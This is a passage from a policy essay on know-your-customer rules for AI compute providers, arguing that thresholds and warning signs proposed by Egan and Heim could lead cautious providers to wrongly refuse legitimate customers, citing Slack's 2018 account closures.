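A high threshold would protect the university group, because the provider would have no duty to check it. It would not protect customers in the middle, such as start-ups with Chinese investors and small resellers that cannot identify all their own customers. A cautious provider may refuse them rather than investigate, especially when a rule counts compute that reaches a restricted company indirectly.

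The warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest could make this worse if providers refused customers because of them. They include internet addresses in a country of concern, managers with ties to its research institutions, and customers from countries on the FATF's call-for-action list. Myanmar is on that list because its financial controls are weak, which is almost no evidence that a Burmese company would misuse an AI model.

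Software companies have already made mistakes of this kind. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people living outside Iran, apparently because they had once connected from there. It later apologised. An account with an AI chip provider is harder to replace than a messaging account because fewer firms offer one.

Compliance costs could also drive out smaller providers, which would leave rejected customers with fewer alternatives. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep a record of every customer above the threshold whom they refuse. Regulators could use those records to look for unjustified refusals, but the records would not include refused customers below the threshold.
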